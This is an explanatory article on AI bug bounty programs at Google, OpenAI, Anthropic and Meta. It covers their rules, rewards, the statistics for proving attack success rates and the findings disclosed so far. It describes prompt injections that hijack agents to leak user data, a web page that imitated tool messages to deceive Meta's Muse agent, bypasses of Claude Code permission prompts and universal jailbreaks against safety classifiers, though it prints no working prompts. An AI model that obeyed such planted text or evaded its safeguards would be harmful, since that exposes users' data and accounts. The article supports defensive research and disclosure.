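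Google (2023) published its first criteria for AI reports on October 26 of that year. They sorted reports by technique, such as prompt attacks, extraction of training data and manipulation of models, and set conditions on the result. A prompt injection qualified if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account or assets. Extracting a system prompt qualified only if the prompt contained sensitive information. The criteria already excluded jailbreaks and factual errors in the user's own session, as well as harmful answers that were available online anyway.

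In the first year, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid over $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to mitigate the problem, similar to the rate across Google's bounty programs, even though AI reports are difficult to reproduce.

By October 2025 Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws. Much of the increase seems to have come from invited researchers. An AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Rewards averaged about $5,700 per report at the event, compared with roughly $360 per report received in the program's first year. The ordinary program's results are therefore a better guide for a company that plans to accept reports from anyone.

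In 2025, Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws, about 5% of the $17.1 million it paid across all its programs. The new AI program paid $350,000 of this according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*, and $390,000 according to heise online's *Google*. Either amount, paid in under three months, is several times what Google paid for AI flaws in the whole first year.

Google's most recent rule changes concern its other bounty programs. Its open-source program stopped accepting product vulnerabilities on October 1, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). In November, Google announced that it would automatically publish reports that earn $10,000 or more from its main program, the Google & Alphabet VRP, if they are submitted on or after December 1, 2026. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*,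 the company will wait at least 30 days after the fix before publishing a report, and researchers can stay anonymous and propose edits.

The announcement doesn't mention the AI program. If Google extended the policy to it, nearly all the published reports would concern rogue actions and leaks of sensitive data, because a report in a $5,000 category earns only $7,500 even with the maximum multiplier. Google summarizes its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence", and researchers on the AI program can already publish their own findings if they give Google reasonable notice and time to fix the flaw.

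## OpenAI and Anthropic: separate programs for security flaws, agent abuse and jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks from their public bounty programs, as Google does, but each also runs a private program that pays selected researchers for one narrowly defined kind. OpenAI further splits its public bounties between conventional security flaws and abuse of its AI products. A researcher therefore has to work out what kind of flaw she has found before she can tell where to send it. Under the rules that the two companies published in 2026, some common findings belong here:

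| Finding | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A server shows one user another user's data | Security Bug Bounty | Bug Bounty |
| A web page makes an agent leak its user's email | Safety Bug Bounty | Not named in the Bug Bounty rules |
| One technique gets answers to a whole set of dangerous biology questions | Bio Bounty, by application | Model Safety Bug Bounty, by application |
| A jailbreak gets help with a cyberattack | Outside the public programs | Separate HackerOne program for Claude Fable 5 |
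| A jailbreak gets rude language | Out of scope | Out of scope |

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing Security Bug Bounty. The new program accepts reports of abuse and safety risks that could cause real harm, even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability.

Most of the program concerns agents, including ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI's browser. An indirect prompt injection qualifies if the attacker's text can reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it take a harmful action or leak the victim's sensitive information. The program also covers OpenAI agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale. Other harmful actions qualify if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. Tests may involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to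 outside apps and data, but the researcher must follow the terms of service of the companies that run those apps.

OpenAI also pays researchers who report leaks of its proprietary information, such as model output that reveals details of how its models reason. Another category, account and platform integrity, includes ways to get around controls on automated use, manipulate the signals that make an account look trustworthy, or escape a suspension. Such flaws mainly harm OpenAI rather than its users. A shop with a similar category could reward a researcher who shows how a customer banned for refund fraud can open a new account.

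OpenAI's safety and security teams triage reports together and can move a report from one program to the other. Suppose the shop's customers can connect their accounts to ChatGPT. If text in a kettle review makes the agent send a customer's order history to a stranger, that is agent hijacking and belongs in the safety program. If OpenAI's connector returns another customer's orders because it doesn't check which account a request came from, that is a permissions flaw, which OpenAI directs to the security program. A report that identifies the faulty component is less likely to be delayed by a transfer between programs.

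OpenAI's two programs also have different maximum rewards. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the safety program pays up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem, and the report must recommend clear steps to fix it. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* puts the security program's maximum at $100,000. Average payments are far lower. A few days after the safety program launched, it had rewarded two reports at an average of $500. The security program had rewarded 417 reports, and its average payment over the previous three months was about $591.

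Jailbreaks are out of scope for OpenAI's safety program. OpenAI lists rude language and facts anyone could find with a search engine as examples of results that don't count. It will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Most jailbreaks would fail the second condition, since the main remedy is further training.

### What "at least 50% of the time" requires

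OpenAI accepts an indirect injection only if it works at least 50% of the time, but its announcement doesn't specify a number of trials. An attack that succeeds in 7 of 10 tries could still fall below that threshold, because one with a true success rate of 45% would succeed at least 7 times in about 10% of ten-try tests.

A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty a small sample leaves. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for success rates. If *n* is the number of tries, *p* the observed success rate and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are:

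(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 7 successes in 10 tries, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so the true rate could easily be below OpenAI's threshold. For 21 successes in 30 tries, the observed rate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 52% to 83%, entirely above the threshold.

With this formula, the lower end exceeds 50% when the observed rate is more than 98/√*n* percentage points above 50%. A researcher can use that to plan her tests:

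| Tries | Successes for an observed rate of 50% | Successes for an interval entirely above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 30 | 15 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 | 32 |
| 100 | 50 | 60 |

OpenAI may accept the observed rate, in which case 7 successes in 10 tries would pass, and so would 5 in 10. The larger sample still helps, because OpenAI's staff may run the attack themselves and get an unlucky result. If the true rate is 60%, ten retests will produce fewer than five successes about one time in six, and three retests will produce fewer than two about one time in three. A researcher who has documented 21 successes in 30 tries has stronger evidence to dispute such a result than one who has documented 7 in 10.

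Reporting only the best of several wordings tends to overstate its success rate. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a harmless test injection, each with a true success rate of 40%, and tries each one ten times. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one version will succeed seven or more times, even though none is better than the others. She should pick a version, stop editing it, and count only the results of new tries.

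Each try should also begin in a new conversation, from the page or request where a victim would start, because the starting point can change the success rate. A few runs without the planted text show whether the agent ever takes the action anyway. The report should count every failure as well as every success.

The threshold makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger, since many agents may read the same planted text. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% requirement far too high, because the right flaw could do substantial damage even if it works in only one scenario. The post also quotes a more flexible passage from the program's rules, under which OpenAI accepts probabilistic exploits if their impact is high and the researcher proves that the result was not a fluke. For example, 6 successes in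 30 tries give an interval of about 10% to 37% for the true success rate. That is well below the threshold, but together with 30 clean runs without the injection, it is strong evidence of a real effect. It is unclear how OpenAI reconciles the two rules, so a researcher with a low-rate attack should begin the report with the harm it could do.

### Anthropic's public program

Anthropic (2026) stopped accepting reports through its unpaid vulnerability disclosure program in May 2026 and directed researchers to its paid program on HackerOne. Its May 7 rules limit the paid program to flaws in its infrastructure and code. They exclude problems with model output, including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which researchers can report by email instead. If the shop adopted these rules, it would pay for a report that the order page opens to the wrong account, but not for a report that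 the assistant gives bad advice about dishwashers.

Anthropic's rules don't list prompt injection as either a flaw in code or an issue with the model's responses. If a planted instruction gets an agent to act because Anthropic's software failed to enforce a permission, the researcher can present it as a flaw in code. If the software worked as designed and the instruction led the model to misuse access that the user had granted, Anthropic could treat it as an issue with the model's responses. OpenAI's rules are clearer because they name agent hijacking and set a test for it. A researcher reporting to Anthropic would do better to focus on the check that failed than on how easily the model followed the instruction.

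Every report needs a working proof of concept. Anthropic may close false or theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI as "Not Applicable", which lowers the researcher's reputation score. The rule doesn't forbid using a scanner or a model to find a flaw, but researchers must validate the result themselves. They must also register test accounts with their HackerOne email alias and add their HackerOne name to each request, which helps Anthropic's staff find the tests in their records.

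Anthropic pays one bounty per underlying issue, however many flaws it causes. A researcher who finds ten commands that slip past the same faulty check gets one payment, whether they file one report or ten. When reports are duplicates, Anthropic rewards only the first one it can fully reproduce, so an early report without clear steps can lose to a later one that has them. Anthropic may also pay $100, at its discretion, for a report that only leads it to describe a risk in its documentation.

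Anthropic treats flaws in a preview or beta product as "non-core" for the first month. New AI features often launch as previews, so rewards are presumably lower when a feature is likely to have the most undiscovered flaws. A researcher could wait until the month ends to report a flaw, but someone else might report it first.

The rules include two notes on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. It normally asks for permission before running a command, but researchers have found ways to bypass that prompt. Anthropic is working on a broader fix. It still welcomes reports of new bypasses, but will probably close them as duplicates if the planned fix covers them. Microsoft has a similar exclusion for patterns of flaw that it is already investigating, but Anthropic names the pattern. Because of this, researchers can decide whether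 the work is worth the risk of a duplicate, though they can't see which bypasses the fix will stop.

The other note is about a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking each time. In this mode it can change any file in its working folder, and other software, such as a developer's test tool, may then run the changed file automatically. The effect is much the same as running a command without permission, but Anthropic holds the user responsible because they turned the mode on. A report would need to show that the agent wrote outside the folder, or that it edited files when the user hadn't chosen the mode.

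Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and offers a safe harbor for research that follows its rules. Researchers may not reveal even the existence of a flaw until the company gives written permission. The rules set no deadline for that permission, although they refer researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines.

### Private bounties for universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden questions. OpenAI and Anthropic pay only for universal jailbreaks, which avoids much of the difficulty Google described in judging and counting jailbreaks. They fix a set of harmful questions in advance, and a jailbreak succeeds if it gets the model to answer them. Reviewers don't have to estimate the harm of one offensive reply or decide whether two tricks that each get a single answer are the same.

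Anthropic set out this approach in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which invited researchers in August 2024 to test safeguards that the company had not yet released. In May 2025 it ran a short challenge against a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers (Anthropic, 2025). These are separate AI systems that screen conversations with its Claude model according to a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The challenge ended on May 18, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a continuing program. OpenAI opened its first round, for ChatGPT Agent, in July 2025, and testing in a second round, for GPT-5, began that September.

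| Program or round | What researchers test | Subject | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Unreleased safeguards | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
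| Anthropic, terms of March 2026 | The classifiers on its most advanced model | A fixed set of biology questions | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | Five biology questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | GPT-5.5 until July 27; GPT-5.6 onward | A fixed biology challenge | $50,000 |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Accepted researchers receive the test questions and free access to a copy of the live model with its classifiers. Anthropic grades the model's answers for detail and accuracy using an internal rubric, and the reward rises with the grade. A technique that gets only vague answers to every question may earn less than the maximum. Researchers can't calculate their reward beforehand because the rubric is private and Anthropic has sole discretion over the amount.

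OpenAI's design leaves less room for judgment. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt could get answers to all five questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for partial success. The earlier round, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), also had a $10,000 prize for the first team to get answers to all ten questions with several prompts.

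The number of questions has a large effect on difficulty. If a prompt has an 80% chance of getting past the safeguards on each question, and the questions are independent, it has about a 33% chance of succeeding on all five in one pass and an 11% chance of succeeding on all ten. Cutting the set from ten to five could have made such a prompt about three times as likely to succeed, though changes to the model and its safeguards may have mattered more.

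In July 2026, OpenAI replaced separate rounds with a continuing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). A continuing program suits products that change every few months because researchers can test each new model soon after its release, without waiting for another round.

### A separate channel for cyber jailbreaks

Both private programs covered only biology when a dispute over cybersecurity showed how hard it is to grade jailbreaks in other fields. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on the model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same software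 flaws that the jailbreak had uncovered. It also announced a HackerOne program for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

With the program came a draft scale for grading such reports, which Anthropic developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Four scores determine a jailbreak's level, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical):

| Score | When it is high |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools can do |
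| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little skill or effort |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated informational and the grading stops. Otherwise the sum of the four scores sets a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

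The baseline for capability gain changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon finding would also score low if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. A researcher who reports a cyber jailbreak should therefore run the same task on other available models and include the results.

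If a company used the discoverability score to set rewards, it would penalize discreet researchers, because a technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and full marks if it is already public. The score makes sense for deciding how fast to respond, since a secret technique is a less urgent threat, but a program could leave it out when setting payment. Anthropic named no reward when it announced the channel, although El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) calls it a bug bounty.

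Chema Alonso, who wrote that article, sees the program as a large change in how seriously companies take jailbreaks, and contrasts it with the exclusion of jailbreaks from the ChatGPT bounty. He also expects the scale to help researchers outside the program. Many papers measure a jailbreak only by how many prompts from a standard list it unblocks, which gives little idea of what an attacker could do with it.

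### What the tests have found

In an early challenge to Anthropic's classifiers, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*. Nobody got answers to more than five of the challenge's ten questions. Anthropic also tested 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a language model. They succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

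Later results are mixed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's defenses had withstood 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, although testers did find narrower ones. Participants in an outside bounty before Fable 5's launch also found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, according to HEAL Security. But in April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. AISI also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

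The GPT-5.5 result shows that hours of failed attempts to break a model are a weak guarantee that its safeguards will hold. The 198,000 attempts were not independent, since many probably repeated ideas that had already failed, and one new method can succeed where all of them did not. CNAS links the faster discoveries to a method that AISI developed in February 2026. A company that relies on a bounty for assurance therefore needs participants with up-to-date methods as well as many hours of testing. The result doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than Anthropic's, because the testers, methods and models all differed.

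On June 30 Anthropic stated that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and it later reported no evidence of a critical-severity one for Fable 5.1. OpenAI did not say in its July announcement whether anyone had won the GPT-5.5 prize. OpenAI has said that it reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra, a later model, to check that they no longer worked. A jailbreak can therefore remain useful for testing after the model it defeated is retired, which is a reason to pay for it even when no single patch fixes it.

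### The dispute over secrecy

One reason to keep these programs private is that a successful report can remain dangerous after the developer fixes the flaw. A shop can publish the details of a faulty order page once it has fixed it, but a report on a universal biology jailbreak contains detailed answers to dangerous questions and a method for getting more. Retraining one model doesn't remove the answers from circulation, and the method might work on another company's model. Publishing the question set could also help attackers by showing them which information the developer considers most dangerous.

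Inviting researchers also has practical advantages. Anthropic wanted outside researchers to test classifiers before release, and said it limited the number of participants in 2025 so that feedback would be timely. Giving participants a designated copy of the model also helps Anthropic distinguish authorized tests from real attempts to misuse Claude. In a program open to everyone, an attacker could ask for help with a biological weapon and claim to be looking for bounties.

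The confidentiality terms are broader than these reasons justify. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's participants may reveal that the program exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to discuss even a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may publish the data they submit. A researcher who disagrees with a grade cannot show the evidence to outsiders, and the company that wrote the rubric makes the final decision.

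*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* also objects to the narrow choice of subjects. The table of rounds supports this objection, since Anthropic's scope shrank from four kinds of weapon and cybersecurity to biology alone while its top reward more than doubled. The cyber program has since filled part of the gap. The post argues that companies should pay for techniques that work in a single case, because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak.

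Anthropic argues that a narrow jailbreak is of limited use to an attacker, particularly when causing harm takes several steps and the technique helps with only one. This justifies paying more for a universal jailbreak, but not paying nothing for a narrow one, because a single answer could give an otherwise capable group the step it was missing. OpenAI's discretionary awards for partial success allow for this possibility, although researchers can't know how often it grants these awards.

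OpenAI's open safety program also lacks a public record. When the forum post appeared, the program had rewarded six reports, and the recent average payment was $250, the program's minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust, but notes that too few participants or a reluctance to pay would produce the same figures. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart without knowing how many reports OpenAI rejected and why. The author recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports with the dangerous details removed, which would also save researchers from working on flaws that don't qualify.

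For the most serious cases, CNAS proposes that US agencies receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on several companies' models and judge their severity before deciding what to publish. This would be slow and expensive for ordinary bounty reports, but it could settle disputes like the one over Fable 5, in which the government and the developer disagreed about the danger. For routine reports, the companies could publish the number of participants, hours, submissions and awards in each round. Anthropic released some of these figures for its early classifier challenge without revealing any successful prompts.

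## Meta's Muse agent: a bounty program with published results

Meta has published results from its bounty program for Muse, its personal AI agent. By November 2, 2026, Meta had received more than 630 submissions and paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. Meta also described five of the findings and what it paid for each. Only one was a prompt injection, and the largest reward went to a flaw in ordinary authentication code.

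### What Muse can reach

Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can send email, book travel, fill out forms and buy things, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It also connects to calendars, health services, smart-home devices, and Instagram and Facebook accounts. If a service has no ready-made connection, Muse can write one or use its own browser, according to UncoverAlpha's *Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram* (2026). Muse therefore meets all three conditions in Willison's rule of thumb for dangerous agents: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

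Each user's Muse runs in Meta's cloud on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. UncoverAlpha summarizes the protections a Meta vice president set out in Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026). The agent works inside a sandbox and never holds a real access token. It gets a stand-in, which a service outside the sandbox replaces with the real token as a request leaves the machine. An injection that made Muse print its tokens would therefore reveal nothing useful. A second agent, Sentinel, checks each request and either allows it, blocks it or asks the user. It is stricter with any process that has read personal data. Other software removes one-time passcodes and password reset links from email and screens incoming text for injections.

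Because of these layers, fooling the model isn't enough for a good report. If a web page gets Muse to try to forward an email but Sentinel stops the request, the attacker gains nothing.

### What Meta pays for

Muse was in a private bounty program before its launch, according to WIRED reporters Newman and Zeff, and Meta then added it to the public program. Meta offers up to $300,000 for a valid report and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user, about 16 times what Microsoft pays for a Critical prompt injection in consumer Copilot.

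The $300,000 tier is for flaws that could turn access to Muse into access to Meta's production services or internal networks, according to Multiplayer.it's *Corsa contro il tempo per un bug da 300.000 dollari*. The main example is a VM escape, in which code breaks out of one user's virtual machine and reaches the host computer or other users' machines. Such a flaw could expose many people at once.

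Meta had to fix several escape flaws shortly before launch, as Koebler reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (2026). According to UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch*, at least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases, and a source at Meta called the fix hasty. None of the five findings Meta later described was an escape, so they are an incomplete record of Muse's security problems.

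Meta bases rewards across its bounty program on the maximum impact its own staff find. If it applies this to Muse, a researcher who reads a token from her own second account can stop there and let Meta work out what a stolen token would give access to. Under its *Payout guidelines*, Meta can then reduce the reward for mitigating factors.

One report to the Muse bounty described an attack that could have exposed a user's VM, including emails and files, but only if the user asked Muse to process a malicious link and then chose "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice. Meta first rated the incident SEV-2 on its internal scale, then lowered it to SEV-3 and said the first rating had been a mistake, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. Meta responded by making the warnings more prominent. An approval prompt only protects users who can tell what they are approving,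 so a report like this should include a screenshot of the prompt and explain why a careful user might accept it.

### The five disclosed findings

| Finding | Reward | Boundary crossed | Was the model at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from outside carried a header that Meta's software trusted | $300,000 | From the internet to Meta's internal test machines | No |
| A web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool | $90,000 | From untrusted content to trusted tool messages | Yes, along with the safeguards around it |
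| Specially formatted text got past the filter for one-time passcodes | $90,000 | From the protected contents of an inbox to the agent | No, the filter was |
| A malicious Android app loaded its own page inside the Muse app | $50,000 | From one phone app to another | No |
| An attacker with access to a Mac ran code through Muse's updater | $1,000 | From the computer to the Muse app's privileges | No |

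The $300,000 flaw involved Meta's authentication check, which trusted requests that had a particular header, a labeled line of information added by a local proxy (a server that passes requests along). After a system migration introduced a second proxy layer, requests from outside could carry the header too. About four months before launch, a researcher used this to reach conversations and tokens on test machines that Meta's employees and engineers were using.

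The shop could make the same mistake in a way that doesn't involve its model. Suppose its order system skips the login check for requests marked as coming from the assistant. If a new server adds that mark to every request, any customer can open everyone's orders.

Meta shut down the affected service, fixed the check and stopped assuming local requests were trustworthy. It has not disclosed how many machines the flaw exposed, what the tokens allowed or whether it revoked them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $300,000 was for the data at risk during testing and how much was for the harm the flaw could have caused after launch.

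The $90,000 prompt injection exploited the way an agent reads web pages. The browsing tool returns a page's text to the model as part of its result, so text on a page that copies the tool's format can look like a message from the tool. This is an example of the problem NIST describes, the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. The model treated the imitation as a real tool message, but eWEEK reports that Muse's safeguards should have blocked the resulting actions.

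The passcode flaw probably earned as much because it could threaten accounts outside Muse. An attacker can enter a victim's email address on another site's login page to trigger a passcode email. If the filter misses the code, Muse can read it, although the attacker still needs an injection or another flaw to get the code from Muse. UncoverAlpha describes the filter as combining fixed rules and a classifier, so a machine learning model may have contributed to the failure, but not the language model that runs the agent.

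On Android, the flaw was in Muse's web view, a browser window inside the app. The web view had privileges that ordinary pages lack, and an attacker's page loaded into it could potentially obtain its credentials. The attack required the victim to already have a malicious app on her phone.

The Mac flaw required access to the victim's computer, which probably explains the low reward, since an attacker with that access can often do serious harm without Muse. But an agent can extend that harm to other devices. In September 2026 the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a separate flaw that let malware on a Mac capture the token that controls Muse. Columbus reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (2026) that Wardle used a compromised session to locate a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the flaw within a day and described the risk as low. The $1,000 reward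 for the Mac updater flaw looks low if code run through the updater could have captured the same token.

### How one award changes the average

Based on the published totals, about 10% of submissions were valid (64 ÷ 630) and the mean reward was about $18,750 ($1.2 million ÷ 64). The largest award was a quarter of the total, and the other 63 findings averaged about $14,300.

The five disclosed awards add up to $531,000. That leaves roughly $669,000 for the other 59 findings, an average of about $11,300 each. A few large awards may be raising that average too, and neither the median nor the range is public.

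Counting reports that earned nothing, Meta paid an average of about $1,900 per report received, compared with roughly $360 in the first year of Google's AI bounties. Meta's average doesn't predict what a newcomer would earn, because some of the money went to people who tested Muse before the public could.

### The classifier and its 100 variations

Meta's classifiers now detect imitated tool messages and 100 variations of the technique, according to eWEEK. Covering the variations is better than blocking one wording, and Meta can rerun them as tests whenever it changes the model or the browsing tool.

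The protection this result implies depends on where the variations came from. If they were a random sample of all possible rewordings, and the classifiers had not seen them before, detecting all 100 would show with 95% confidence that the classifiers miss no more than about 3% of rewordings, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At a 3% miss rate, an attacker who tried 100 new, independent wordings would still have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

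If Meta's engineers wrote the variations and adjusted the classifiers until they caught every one, the result does not reliably predict how the classifiers would handle a new attack. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their attempts are not a random sample. In CAISI's tests, attacks written for a specific model succeeded far more often than already known attacks.

The disclosure gives no false-positive rate either. A classifier that flagged every web page as malicious would also detect all 100 variations, but it would make Muse useless. Even a low rate matters for a popular agent. If Muse agents read ten million harmless pages a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alarms daily. If those alarms led to warnings, users might learn to click through them, which would weaken the approval step too.

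The detection result also doesn't show what happens when the classifiers miss an attack. Meta could test this by turning the classifiers off and checking whether Sentinel and the other safeguards stop the forbidden action. If they do, the wording of the attack matters much less.

A researcher who finds a way around the new classifiers may still earn a bounty, because the general rules on Meta's bounty site allow payment for a later report that shows a flaw remains after an earlier one. She could plant harmless marker text on a page she controls and check whether Muse still treats it as a tool message. If it does, she should look for an action that gets past the safeguards, since that was the serious part of the original finding.

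### Muse and Meta's wider program

Meta's general rules are less specific about language models than its offer for Muse. They cover "integral privacy or security issues" in the models, including ways to extract training data. They don't mention jailbreaks, but they require a security or privacy risk, and most jailbreaks probably wouldn't meet that requirement.

Meta's payout guidelines from before Muse's launch include a set of limits that appear to apply to AI products:

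| What the attacker achieves | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Access to private user content | $130,000 |
| Access to sensitive internal Meta data | $30,000 |
| Privileged or dangerous actions and changes to sensitive data | $20,000 |
| "Prompt smuggling", which the guidelines don't define | $5,000 |

Google, by contrast, ranks harmful actions above data leaks. Meta paid $90,000 for the tool-message injection, more than four times its older limit for dangerous actions. Either Muse has more generous terms or Meta decided that the attack also put private content at risk. The maximums are a poor guide to typical payments. For example, Meta paid $10,000 for a flaw that exposed other people's Meta AI prompts, according to TechRadar's *Bug that would expose user AI prompts and responses patched*.

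The Muse bounty also looks unusual beside Meta's yearly totals for all products. Those totals come from Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) and from Meta (2025), a review published on November 26, 2025, before the year ended.

| Program | Submissions | Valid | Valid share | Total paid | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All products, 2024 | Nearly 10,000 | Nearly 600 | About 6% | Over $2.3 million | About $3,800 |
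| All products, 2025 to late November | About 13,000 | Almost 800 | About 6% | Over $4 million | About $5,000 |
| Muse, to November 2, 2026 | More than 630 | 64 | About 10% | About $1.2 million | About $18,750 |

Muse had about 8% as many valid findings as the whole program in 2025 but paid out about 30% as much money. Its higher maximum awards and the single $300,000 award each explain part of that difference.

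The gap between the 10% of Muse reports that were valid and the 6% for Meta's whole program is harder to interpret, because the Muse figures appear to include the private phase. The largest award was for a flaw found four months before launch. Companies usually invite researchers with good records, who send fewer weak reports, and a product still in development tends to have more flaws to find. For example, if invited researchers sent 130 of the 630 reports and 39 of those (30%) were valid, then the public sent 500 reports, of which 25 (5%) were valid. The public's share would then be slightly below the figure for Meta's whole program.

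The counts may also measure different things, because Meta's yearly figures count valid reports while the Muse figure counts valid findings, which could combine several reports of one flaw. Muse had been open to the public for less than two months when Meta published its results, so some of the 630 submissions may still have been awaiting triage. The valid share would rise if Meta later accepted some of them.

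## Burp Suite: finding the leak of other people's Meta AI prompts

Meta paid Sandeep Hodkasia, the founder of the security testing company AppSecure, $10,000 for finding a leak of other people's Meta AI prompts. He found the flaw with Burp Suite, a set of web testing tools from PortSwigger. When he changed one number in a request, Meta's server returned someone else's content, though the model behaved normally throughout.

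### One number in an edit request

Meta AI can generate an image from a written prompt and then edit it. Sandeep Hodkasia (2025), in *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts and generated content*, describes how he asked for an image, clicked "Edit" and typed a meaningless instruction, such as a hyphen. He used Burp Suite to intercept the request as it left his browser. The request's `media_set_id` field contained a number identifying the stored image and its prompt. He replaced it with the number of another user's set and forwarded the request. The server returned that user's original prompt and the generated result.

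Meta's server accepted the number from any logged-in user without checking who owned the set. Security researchers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. An attacker could find valid numbers in shared links, or guess them because the numbers followed a predictable format. Long random numbers would have prevented guessing, but shared links would still have revealed valid ones, so the server needed to check ownership.

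Hodkasia reported the flaw on December 26, 2024. Meta deployed a temporary fix on January 24, 2025, and he says the full fix came on April 24, almost four months after his report. TechRadar gives only the January date. A researcher who sees a flaw disappear should ask whether the fix is final before publishing, since a temporary fix may leave other ways to exploit the flaw.

Press accounts make the leak sound broader than what Hodkasia demonstrated. TechCrunch's *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content* (2025) describes access to private prompts and AI-generated responses, which could mean whole chats. Hodkasia demonstrated access to images and their prompts, and Meta's explanation of the award also refers to prompts and generated media. Both accounts give the same report date, first fix and reward, so they almost certainly describe the same flaw. Hodkasia lists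 exposure of private conversations as a possible consequence, but his published steps don't retrieve a text-only chat. Meta told him it had found no evidence of abuse.

A separate controversy in June 2025 concerned the Meta AI app's Discover feed, where users made conversations public, often without realizing it. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025) reports that Meta insisted this was not a bug. A confusing sharing button can expose as much private information as a missing ownership check, but a bounty program may treat it as a design complaint.

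### What an intercepting proxy sees

Burp Suite includes an intercepting proxy, which sits between a tester's browser and a website. It records each request and reply, and it can hold a request while the tester edits it. Burp's built-in browser trusts a certificate that Burp creates, which lets Burp decrypt the tester's traffic and encrypt it again before sending it on, but gives the tester no access to other people's traffic.

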